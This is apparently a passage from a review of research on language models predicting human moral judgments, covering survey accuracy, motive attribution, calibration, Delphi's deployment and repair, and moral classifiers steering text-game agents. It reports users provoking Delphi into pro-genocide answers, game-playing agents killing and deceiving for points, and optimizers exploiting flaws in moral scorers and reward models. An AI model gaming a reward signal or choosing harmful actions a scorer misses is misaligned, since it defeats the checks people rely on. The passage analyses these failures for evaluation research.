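| Country | GPT-4.1, correlation | GPT-4.1, squared error | Llama, correlation | Llama, squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Sweden | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| India | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
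| France | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Greece | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Japan | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

By squared error, both models predicted Japan worst, and the United States was among the three countries each predicted best. But Llama did best in India and South Africa, and GPT-4.1 did worse in Denmark and France than in India, so accuracy doesn't simply depend on whether a country is rich and Western. The ranking is also imprecise, since with 36 questions the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.01 to 0.60.

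A correlation of 0.60 sounds like a fair amount of knowledge about 32 countries. To see how much it really shows, we need to know what a simple rule would score, and the published figures are enough to work this out. Write *V_h* for the variance of the human averages, *V_m* for the variance of the predictions and *r* for their correlation. Then

squared error = (average bias)² + *V_h* + *V_m* − 2*r*√(*V_h* × *V_m*).

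Dillion and colleagues also give regression slopes. If the slopes are for predicting the human averages from the model's, each equals *r*√(*V_h*/*V_m*), and solving the two equations gives a *V_h* of about 0.41 from GPT-4.1's figures and 0.40 from Llama's. Both models were compared with the same human data, so the two values should match, and their closeness supports this reading of the slopes.

Always answering 2.86, the human average over all countries and questions, would therefore give a squared error of about 0.41. GPT-4.1's was 0.43 and Llama's was 0.34. GPT-4.1 has the higher correlation because it better distinguishes high averages from low ones, but it exaggerates the differences between them.

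The same calculation for the averages of all countries combined gives a variance of about 0.23. So differences between questions account for roughly 0.23 of the 0.41, and differences between countries on the same question account for the other 0.18. A predictor that gave every country the international average for each question would have a squared error of about 0.18 and a correlation of √(0.23/0.41), or 0.75, even though it ignores national differences. The correlation of 0.60 is therefore no evidence that GPT-4.1 can predict how countries differ. Someone who already had survey answers from 31 countries would probably predict the 32nd better by averaging them than by using either model.

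### Why 0.60 is not comparable with 0.95

In the same paper, GPT-5's predictions correlated 0.95 or more with Americans' ratings of moral scenarios. The correlation fell to 0.60 outside the United States, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show that the change in population caused the drop.

The biggest difference is the spread of the human averages. On the 30 original scenarios that Schröder and colleagues took from the same 2023 set, the averages had a variance of about 8.3 on a nine-point scale. The variance of the survey averages is only about 1.6 if we treat the survey's answer scales as five-point ones and stretch them to the same length. A predictor that made random errors with a variance of 1 on both would be equally accurate on both, but its correlation with the human averages would be √(8.3/9.3) = 0.94 on the scenarios and √(1.6/2.6) = 0.78 on the survey.

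The tasks also differed, since models rated acts in the scenario test but estimated a population's average answers to general questions about family life in the survey test. GPT-5 rated scenarios but was not included in the survey test. Even for the United States, GPT-4.1's survey correlation was only 0.69, so much of the gap must come from something other than nationality. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same scenarios, carefully translated, against ratings collected in each country.

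### Individuals and the spread of opinion

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether Llama could predict what a particular person would say. For 500 respondents from each country, they gave the model the person's sex, age, country, education, work history, religion and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Llama answered the 36 questions in that person's place. Over 547,419 answers, the correlation between Llama's answers and the respondents' own was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation ranged from 0.43 in Iceland to 0.15 in Israel.

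The table again compares the models' results with those of simple rules, using variances calculated the same way as before.

| What is predicted | Predictor | Correlation | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country averages | GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Country averages | Llama | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Country averages | Always 2.86 | none | about 0.41 |
| Country averages | True international average for the question | about 0.75 | about 0.18 |
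| Individual answers | Llama, from a demographic profile | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Individual answers | Always 2.86 | none | about 1.56 |
| Individual answers | True country average for the question | about 0.51 | about 1.15 |

Giving everyone in a country that country's true average answer would have worked much better than Llama's role-play. So the low figure isn't only due to people being unpredictable. Llama's view of each country was also inaccurate, and having to choose one whole-number answer for each person probably added noise. The result covers only one model and one kind of profile. A newer model, or one that had seen some of a person's other opinions, might do much better.

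Models are better at describing the spread of opinion, if the question is put the right way. Researchers have often asked a model the same question hundreds of times and treated the answers as a simulated population. This works badly because the model keeps giving nearly the same answer. Dillion and colleagues compared it with asking once for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They measured the mismatch as

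½ Σᵣ |*p*(*r*) − *q*(*r*)|,

where *p*(*r*) is the share of people who chose answer *r* and *q*(*r*) is the model's share. This is the fraction of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. For GPT-5 on the moral scenarios, asking once for percentages cut it from 0.54 to 0.27. For GPT-4.1 on the survey, with all countries combined, it fell from 0.52 to 0.13.

A developer who wants to know how contested an act is should therefore ask the model for percentages. But a mismatch of 0.27 is still large, and Qwen-3-32B often failed to return usable percentages.

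### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model can also match people's average moral verdict while differing from them about the person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatment he never gave. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated Dr Bauer's moral character and motives on six-point scales for an earlier study. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models, each answering as 200 simulated people per version.

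The table shows how much the ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, using the smaller human sample.

| Rating | People | Range over five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

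People and models all rated Dr Bauer more favorably for reporting. But people didn't see the report as a sign of kindness and suspected more ill will behind it, whereas every model rated Dr Bauer's wish to help as stronger.

The models also match people's ratings of moral character only roughly. Their average ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at between 0.90 and 0.95 in this sample, but with only four points, even a correlation of 0.92 could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 while giving almost the same character rating to silence (4.09) and to going to the newspaper (4.08).

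Different motives matter for prediction because a new case can separate considerations that went together in the old ones. Suppose one predictor always predicts approval of reporting wrongdoing, and another does so unless the reporter acts out of spite. They give the same answers in every case without spite, so a test made only of such cases can't distinguish them, but they will give different answers about an employee who reports a rival the day after losing a promotion to him. In Wu and Dreher's data, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower among people, and at most 0.07 points lower in most of the models. The ratings were given at the same time, so these associations don't prove that perceived hostility lowers character ratings. The associations are also small. People's character ratings would be about 0.7 points lower at maximum perceived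 hostility than at none.

*MoCa* found a similar pattern in older models, over many more stories. Newer models agreed with people more, but still gave different weight than people did to factors such as whether a death was inevitable or whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) extended the work to Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1. When a whistleblower reported, all five models rated them as more eager to help, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The study compared only ratings of motives, so it doesn't show how well the newer models match people's verdicts.

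Its free-text experiment is more informative about new cases. Earlier, 201 people had read about an insurance employee, Stephan, whose colleagues gave customers misleading advice, and had explained in writing why he acted as he did. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%, while adding one about moving an armchair left it at 7% or less.

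So Gemma can take a bad motive into account when the text supplies a reason for one, but it rarely infers one otherwise. Its predictions are probably most likely to be wrong where people infer things the text doesn't state. But no human participants read the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether the grudge changed Gemma's predictions too little, too much or about the right amount.

Wu and Shi also checked whether Gemma's internal activations showed suspicions that were missing from its ratings. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the activations how strongly a text expressed a given motive. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department, the probe's reading for hostility was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference that could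 be due to chance. The probe's reading for duty was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. For concern for others, the reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79.

If these readings are right, asking Gemma to be more candid wouldn't produce the missing suspicion, because its internal states contain little of it. The inflated ratings for duty and concern might be easier to correct, since the output could be adjusted against human data. But a linear probe can miss information stored in other forms, and the researchers could read the internal states of only one fairly small model.

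### Does confidence track error?

An unreliable predictor is still useful if its confidence is lower when it is wrong, because people can then judge the low-confidence cases themselves. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 has no such exact standard, but higher confidence should at least go with smaller errors.

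Dillion and colleagues asked three models for a confidence score on each of 144 moral scenarios, then correlated the scores with how much people disagreed and with two kinds of error. If low confidence were a useful warning, these correlations would be clearly negative.

| Model | Confidence and human disagreement | Confidence and error in the average | Confidence and error in the distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
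| GPT-3.5 | −0.22 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.44 | −0.02 | −0.39 |

GPT-5 was less confident about acts that divided people and when its predicted percentages were further from the truth. But its confidence had almost no correlation with how far it was from people's average rating (−0.02 across 144 scenarios). The 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.14, so any real link must be weak. GPT-4o-mini tended to be more confident when its error was larger.

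These findings about GPT-5 are compatible because disagreement among people is separate from error by the model, so a confidence score that tracks disagreement gives little warning of error. If half of a population rates an act at 3 and the other half at −3, a model's confidence may be low even though it predicts the average of 0 exactly. People may also agree almost completely about an act that the model has misread, as GPT-4o-mini did with the marathon runner who merely ran on the course.

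In the scenario test, however, the prompt asked each model to rate the act and then say how confident it was in that rating, not how confident it was that the rating would be close to people's average. A person can be certain that an act is wrong while having little idea what everyone else thinks, so the −0.02 may understate how well GPT-5 could predict its own errors if asked directly.

In the survey, however, other models were asked directly for their confidence in each estimate of a country's average answer. Across all pairs of country and question, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.04 for GPT-4.1 and −0.22 for Llama. Even Llama's correlation has little practical value. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, dropping the less confident half of its predictions would reduce its average error by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT-4.1's confidence was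 more useful for comparing whole countries (a correlation of −0.42), but that figure is based on 32 data points.

Models do better when asked how much people disagree than when asked how confident they are in their own answers. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual values. A developer could use such estimates to flag contested questions, but they would not flag questions on which people agree and the model is wrong.

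### Training a model to be calibrated

Fine-tuning can improve the probabilities a model gives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) trained three small open models on *SCRUPLES*. One task used its Reddit stories, with the votes reduced to whether the narrator was right or wrong. The other used its dilemmas, in which paid workers had chosen the less ethical of two actions. In one dilemma, the first action was posting amateur work on a piano forum and the second was being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting the narrator. Workers chose the second as less ethical 80% of the time, but before fine-tuning Mistral-7B gave the first a probability of 95%.

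The researchers scored the models by cross-entropy, the average of −Σⱼ *y*(*j*) log *p*(*j*), where *y*(*j*) is the share of people who gave verdict *j* and *p*(*j*) is the model's probability for that verdict. Lower scores are better. A model that always assigns 50% to each of two verdicts scores log 2, or 0.693.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
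| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved, and Llama's improved a lot on the stories. But on the dilemmas, two of the three fine-tuned models still did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A second measure, based on the numbers of votes, improved by 5% to 32%. The older BERT and RoBERTa models that Lourie and colleagues had trained on the same collections still had better cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also depends on how well a model tells cases apart, so a lower score doesn't by itself prove better calibration.

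All the test items came from the same two collections as the training items. Calibration on familiar cases need not carry over to new ones, even if nothing about the model or people's verdicts changes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 familiar verdicts with 90% confidence. Of these, 900 concern everyday conflicts, where it is right 95% of the time, and 100 concern duties at work, where it is right 45% of the time. Altogether it gets 855 + 45 = 900 right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. An employer then uses it on a mixture that is half everyday conflicts and half duties at work. Its accuracy at 90% confidence is now

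0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

The usual fix is to rescale all the model's probabilities by one constant, chosen on held-out examples. That wouldn't help here, because the model is already right on 90% of the held-out examples where its confidence is 90%.

A change of population can break calibration in another way. Suppose 90% of American workers condemn an act and 40% of people elsewhere do. A model fine-tuned on American votes would learn to forecast 90%, which is exactly right for the American workers but badly overconfident for the other group.

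Anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence in a new setting therefore has to check it there. Comparing 100 randomly chosen predictions made with 90% confidence against human verdicts would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy to 70%, but could easily miss a fall to 80%.

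## What happened when moral judgment models were put to use

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website on 14 October 2021, where anyone could type in a situation and get a verdict. A later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that the site had received over four million queries by 2022. Unlike in most of the experiments described so far, the test items came from members of the public rather than researchers, and many of these users were trying to make the model fail.

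### What users found

The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe some early results from Delphi in an article for the Carnegie Council. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable. It also gave favourable answers for $15,000 and $15 million, and an unfavourable one only at $15 billion. The first version rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong, perhaps because people disapprove of most acts described as violent. Users also got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers without much difficulty.

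Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that people can easily reason through but Delphi can get wrong. They say the training data contained too few such trade-offs between harms and benefits. If "creates jobs" appears mostly in descriptions of good acts in the training data, a model might give the phrase far too much weight here.

In its own checks, the team found less dramatic errors, such as the wrong judgment about eating with the left hand in India. Few people would share an answer like that, and many users wouldn't recognise it as wrong.

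The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to tick three boxes before asking anything. It also changed the model, whose answer to "Aborting a baby" went from "It's murder" in an early version to "It's acceptable" in version 1.0.4. In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The poll was about law, but moral opinion is presumably divided too, and users could not learn that from either answer.

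### Why shared failures don't give an error rate

With four million queries, a 1% error rate would produce 40,000 wrong answers and a 10% rate would produce 400,000. Either would give people far more than enough examples to share widely on social media.

People are also much more likely to share a wrong answer than a right one. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *a* the chance that a user shares a wrong answer and *b* the chance that a user shares a right one. The share of posted answers that are wrong is

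*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

Suppose users post one of every 100 wrong answers and one of every 10,000 right answers. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 84% of the posted answers would be wrong. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, 96% would be wrong. Someone who saw only the posts could hardly tell the two models apart.

Users also chose what to ask, and after seeing Delphi answer a question about genocide badly, they could try dozens of variations. Even a complete log of the queries would therefore probably overstate the error rate on ordinary questions. Comparing Delphi's answers with human judgments on a random sample of the queries would have estimated its error rate on the website, but not in other services.

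The failures are still good evidence for some claims. A single answer in favour of genocide shows that a model can give one, whatever its average accuracy. Untrained users also found such answers quickly, which matters to anyone planning a public service.

### Repairing Delphi

Jiang and colleagues added verdicts on 78,131 of these queries to Delphi's training data and called the improved model Delphi+. This cut the error rate on statements about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. About 13,000 of the queries concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. At least three paid workers looked at each query together with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. Seeing the answer first may have made them more likely to accept it.

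Before the repair, Delphi's answers denied some rights to rich people as well as poor people, but they contained no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

The human-rights statements all came from templates, so the improvement doesn't show how many of the failures that users found were fixed. When the team reworded the statements, for example from "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people should have the right to own property", the original Delphi's error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, and Delphi+'s was 0.1%. Many of the original errors may therefore have come from reading a statement about rights as a claim about how the world is. For example, someone who answers "no" to "people from North Korea have the right to a fair trial" may be describing the country's courts.

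The team also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with explicit rules. Given a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

1. It splits the query into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole.
2. Delphi judges the query, the parts and the paraphrases. Separately, rules such as "do not kill", based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, produce judgments from the likely causes and effects of the act, which another language model supplies.
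3. The program marks pairs of judgments that logically conflict.
4. It looks for the set of judgments that keeps as many as possible while avoiding conflicts, and takes a majority vote within that set. In choosing the set, it gives Delphi's judgments of the query and its paraphrases three times the weight of the others.

The hybrid condemns the genocide in this example. On difficult, morally charged queries from the public website, it was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi, and on ordinary Norm Bank items it was 2.0% less accurate. If these are percentage points and a share *q* of a service's queries resemble the difficult ones, the hybrid is more accurate overall only if

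3.7*q* > 2.0(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 35%. Few services would receive so many. But a developer might still prefer the hybrid, because approving of an atrocity does more damage than misjudging a breach of manners.

### Testing Delphi with standard questionnaires

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports a more systematic outside test. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, of Canada's National Research Council, gave Delphi version 1.0.4 questions adapted from published psychology questionnaires and stories. They didn't choose the questions to make Delphi fail, so the results are better evidence of how often it fails on such material.

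Sixteen of the stories described behaviour that is odd but not immoral, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated these 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 (69%) wrong. With so few stories, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 34 percentage points, but even the low end of that range is about a third. Delphi's training may have contributed to this, because it covered manners and other social norms as well as morals, which makes "bad" an ambiguous label.

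Delphi also gave contradictory answers. It disagreed that an action that conforms to society's traditions can never be wrong, but also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. It disagreed with every questionnaire item that justified harming someone for a greater good, yet rated diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five as acceptable. It rated pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley as wrong. The different answers to the two trolley cases aren't clearly a failure of prediction, because people also find pushing the man less acceptable, and a model of people's judgments should reproduce their inconsistencies.

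Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers resembled the moral outlook of young, educated, liberal Westerners, which they think roughly describes the workers who labelled its training data. The link to the workers is indirect, since nobody recorded their politics. Delphi's answers gave most weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty, authority and purity. However, people with this outlook tend not to condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi's answers condemned all five acts of this sort.

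### Choosing the option with the best score

A person can ignore a moral judgment model's silly answer about potatoes. When a program uses the model's scores to choose between actions, there may be no one checking the scores, and choosing by score favours actions that the model has overrated.

Suppose that each option has a true value *V*, meaning how favourably people would judge it, and that the model's score is *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is an error. Let *V* and *E* be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then correlates 0.71 with the true value. A program considers *n* options and picks the one with the highest score. If *mₙ* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner has on average

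score = √2 × *mₙ*, and true value = *mₙ*/√2.

Half of the winning score is error, although the average error over all options is zero.

If the model also misjudges one option in 1,000, giving a score of 8 to a terrible act with a true value of −10, such an option will almost always be chosen when it is available.

| Options considered | Winner's average score, no blunders | Winner's average true value, no blunders | Chance that a blunder is available | Winner's average true value, with blunders |
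| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −5.5 |

Without blunders, searching more options still finds better ones, though the score increasingly overestimates how good they are. With blunders, choosing among 10 options helps, but choosing among 1,000 usually ends in disaster. The model is the same throughout, and the blunder would lower its held-out accuracy by only 0.1 points.

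Using the score to select options therefore creates its own distribution shift. The selected options are not a random sample, and they contain far more of the model's mistakes than the test set did. Training a system to get high scores can increase the shift, because the system learns to produce new options that score well, including ones unlike anything in the model's training data.

Moral judgment models can still be useful for light selection among a language model's outputs. Jiang and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-2, write five-sentence stories and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive of its candidate sentences. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the best competing stories on qualities such as care and fairness, with no loss in writing quality. The candidates were ordinary sentences from short stories, so Delphi was unlikely to misread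 one disastrously.

### Moral classifiers in text games

Text adventure games allow a stronger test, because stealing or killing often helps a program score points. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked harmful actions in more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 games from the 1980s. They rated the severity of each harmful action from 1 to 3, with murder rated 3 and theft 2. These labels follow the researchers' own scheme, not a survey of opinion.

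Their player was an existing program called CALM. A language model suggests actions, and the program learns an estimate *Q* of how many points each will eventually bring. To restrain it, the researchers used RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS. They turned each action into a first-person sentence to match that training data, so that "take lamp" would become "I take lamp." The adjusted estimate was

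*Q*′ = *Q* − 10 if the classifier's immorality score is above a threshold, and *Q*′ = *Q* otherwise.

A penalty of 10 effectively bans an action. The classifier was not very good. It got 63.4% of the hard commonsense items in ETHICS right. On actions from the games, it gave a harmful action a higher score than a harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used some of the games' own labels to set the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless actions.

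| Player | Average harm per game | Share of available points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the games' true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Harm fell by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own averages. The reduction is substantial for a weak classifier on unfamiliar material, but two games accounted for slightly more than half of it. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games and rose in the other three.

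Using the true labels in place of the classifier's predictions removed nearly all the harm, so most of the harm that remained with the classifier came from its mistakes. It made these mistakes partly because its input was the action without the scene. "I take lamp", for example, doesn't show whether the lamp belongs to somebody else.

The penalty also gives a player a reason to find harmful actions that the classifier misses, since harmful actions can earn points. In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Throughout training, CALM did less harm with the classifier than without it, so there is no sign that players found many such actions. But CALM earned under 4% of the available points, so this was a weak test of whether a more capable player would find them.

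A later and larger collection, MACHIAVELLI, contains 134 games with labels for deception, killing, spying and other wrongs. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each wrong on some of the games and tested it on others with quite different content. Average accuracy was 88.8%, and the classifiers caught 89.6% of the actions they were trained to detect. The average F1 score was only 24.4%, because most of the actions they flagged were harmless.

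The published figures for killing show how this can happen. Accuracy was 92.5%, recall 94.2% and F1 20.3%. Since F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, precision was about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine flagged actions involved no killing. The figures also imply that only about 1% of all the actions involved killing, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 99% accurate.

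Mujtaba and colleagues then used the classifiers to steer players that had already learned to maximise points. The probability of choosing action *a* became

π(*a*) = (1 − α) × *P*_game(*a*) + α × *P*_moral(*a*),

where *P*_game comes from the trained player and *P*_moral favours actions that the classifier scores as free of a particular wrong. The table gives averages over ten games. Wrongs are relative to a player that chooses at random, which scores 100.

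| Player | Points | All wrongs | Killing | Deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

The "artificial conscience" is an earlier method from the MACHIAVELLI team. It penalises harmful actions while the player is learning, much as in *Jiminy Cricket*. Each killing or deception figure for the steered players comes from players steered against that wrong.

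The classifiers clearly transferred to new games, since they halved killing relative to random play. But at α = 1 the player ignores what it learned about winning, and it earned no more points than the random player. The artificial conscience kept nearly all the points and removed most of the extra wrongdoing, though it reduced killing and deception less. Even when the true labels steered the player, it lost more than half of the points, so false alarms can't be the main reason for the loss.

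### Reward models and general preferences

The game classifiers predict moral features of actions. The scores developers use to train chatbots usually come from a reward model, which predicts general preferences, such as which of two answers a person would find more accurate or helpful. Moral considerations are only one of many influences on those preferences. Results on reward models are therefore relevant to moral judgment models only by analogy, but researchers have studied reward models much more, and reward models also score text that another system has learned to produce.

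A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Training fits the scores to people's choices through

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = e^(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / (e^(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + e^(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from existing tests. The unfamiliar prompts may account for some of the fall, but the task also became harder. Models had to pick the better of two answers in the old test, and must pick the best of four in most of the new one. A model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.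 Its errors probably overlap, which would make this calculated drop smaller than 17 points, but the change of format could still explain much of the fall.

The part of the test closest to moral judgment measures whether the model prefers a suitable response to a potentially harmful request. The 21 top models listed scored 88% to 97% on this part, compared with 35% to 66% on following precise instructions. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided safety questions on which users might disagree, so these are again high scores on clear-cut cases.

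They also found that a high score didn't guarantee good results in training. When the reward model and the chatbot it trained came from different families of language model, the chatbot could turn out much worse, possibly because its answers were less like those the reward model was trained on.

A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describes how the problem grows during training. As the chatbot learns, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores can become badly calibrated or easier to exploit. The survey advises developers to look for answers that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

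New users can cause a distribution shift even when nothing is optimising against a score. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared chatbots trained on prompts from a different period, user group or region with chatbots trained on prompts like those in the test. It measured how well models follow instructions, and didn't involve reward models or moral verdicts. The mismatched chatbots lost 73% of the comparisons on average. Those trained on a different period did only slightly worse than the matched ones (they lost 44% and won 37%), but those trained on a different user group or region lost 88% and won at most 2%. These figures show how often the mismatched answer was worse, not by how much, and they come from three fairly small models.

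When a moral judgment model steers another system, following the survey's advice means collecting human verdicts on the options that system chooses. In the example with 1,000 options, checking 100 random options would have only a 9.5% chance of finding a blunder, while checking 100 options the system chose would find about 63 blunders.
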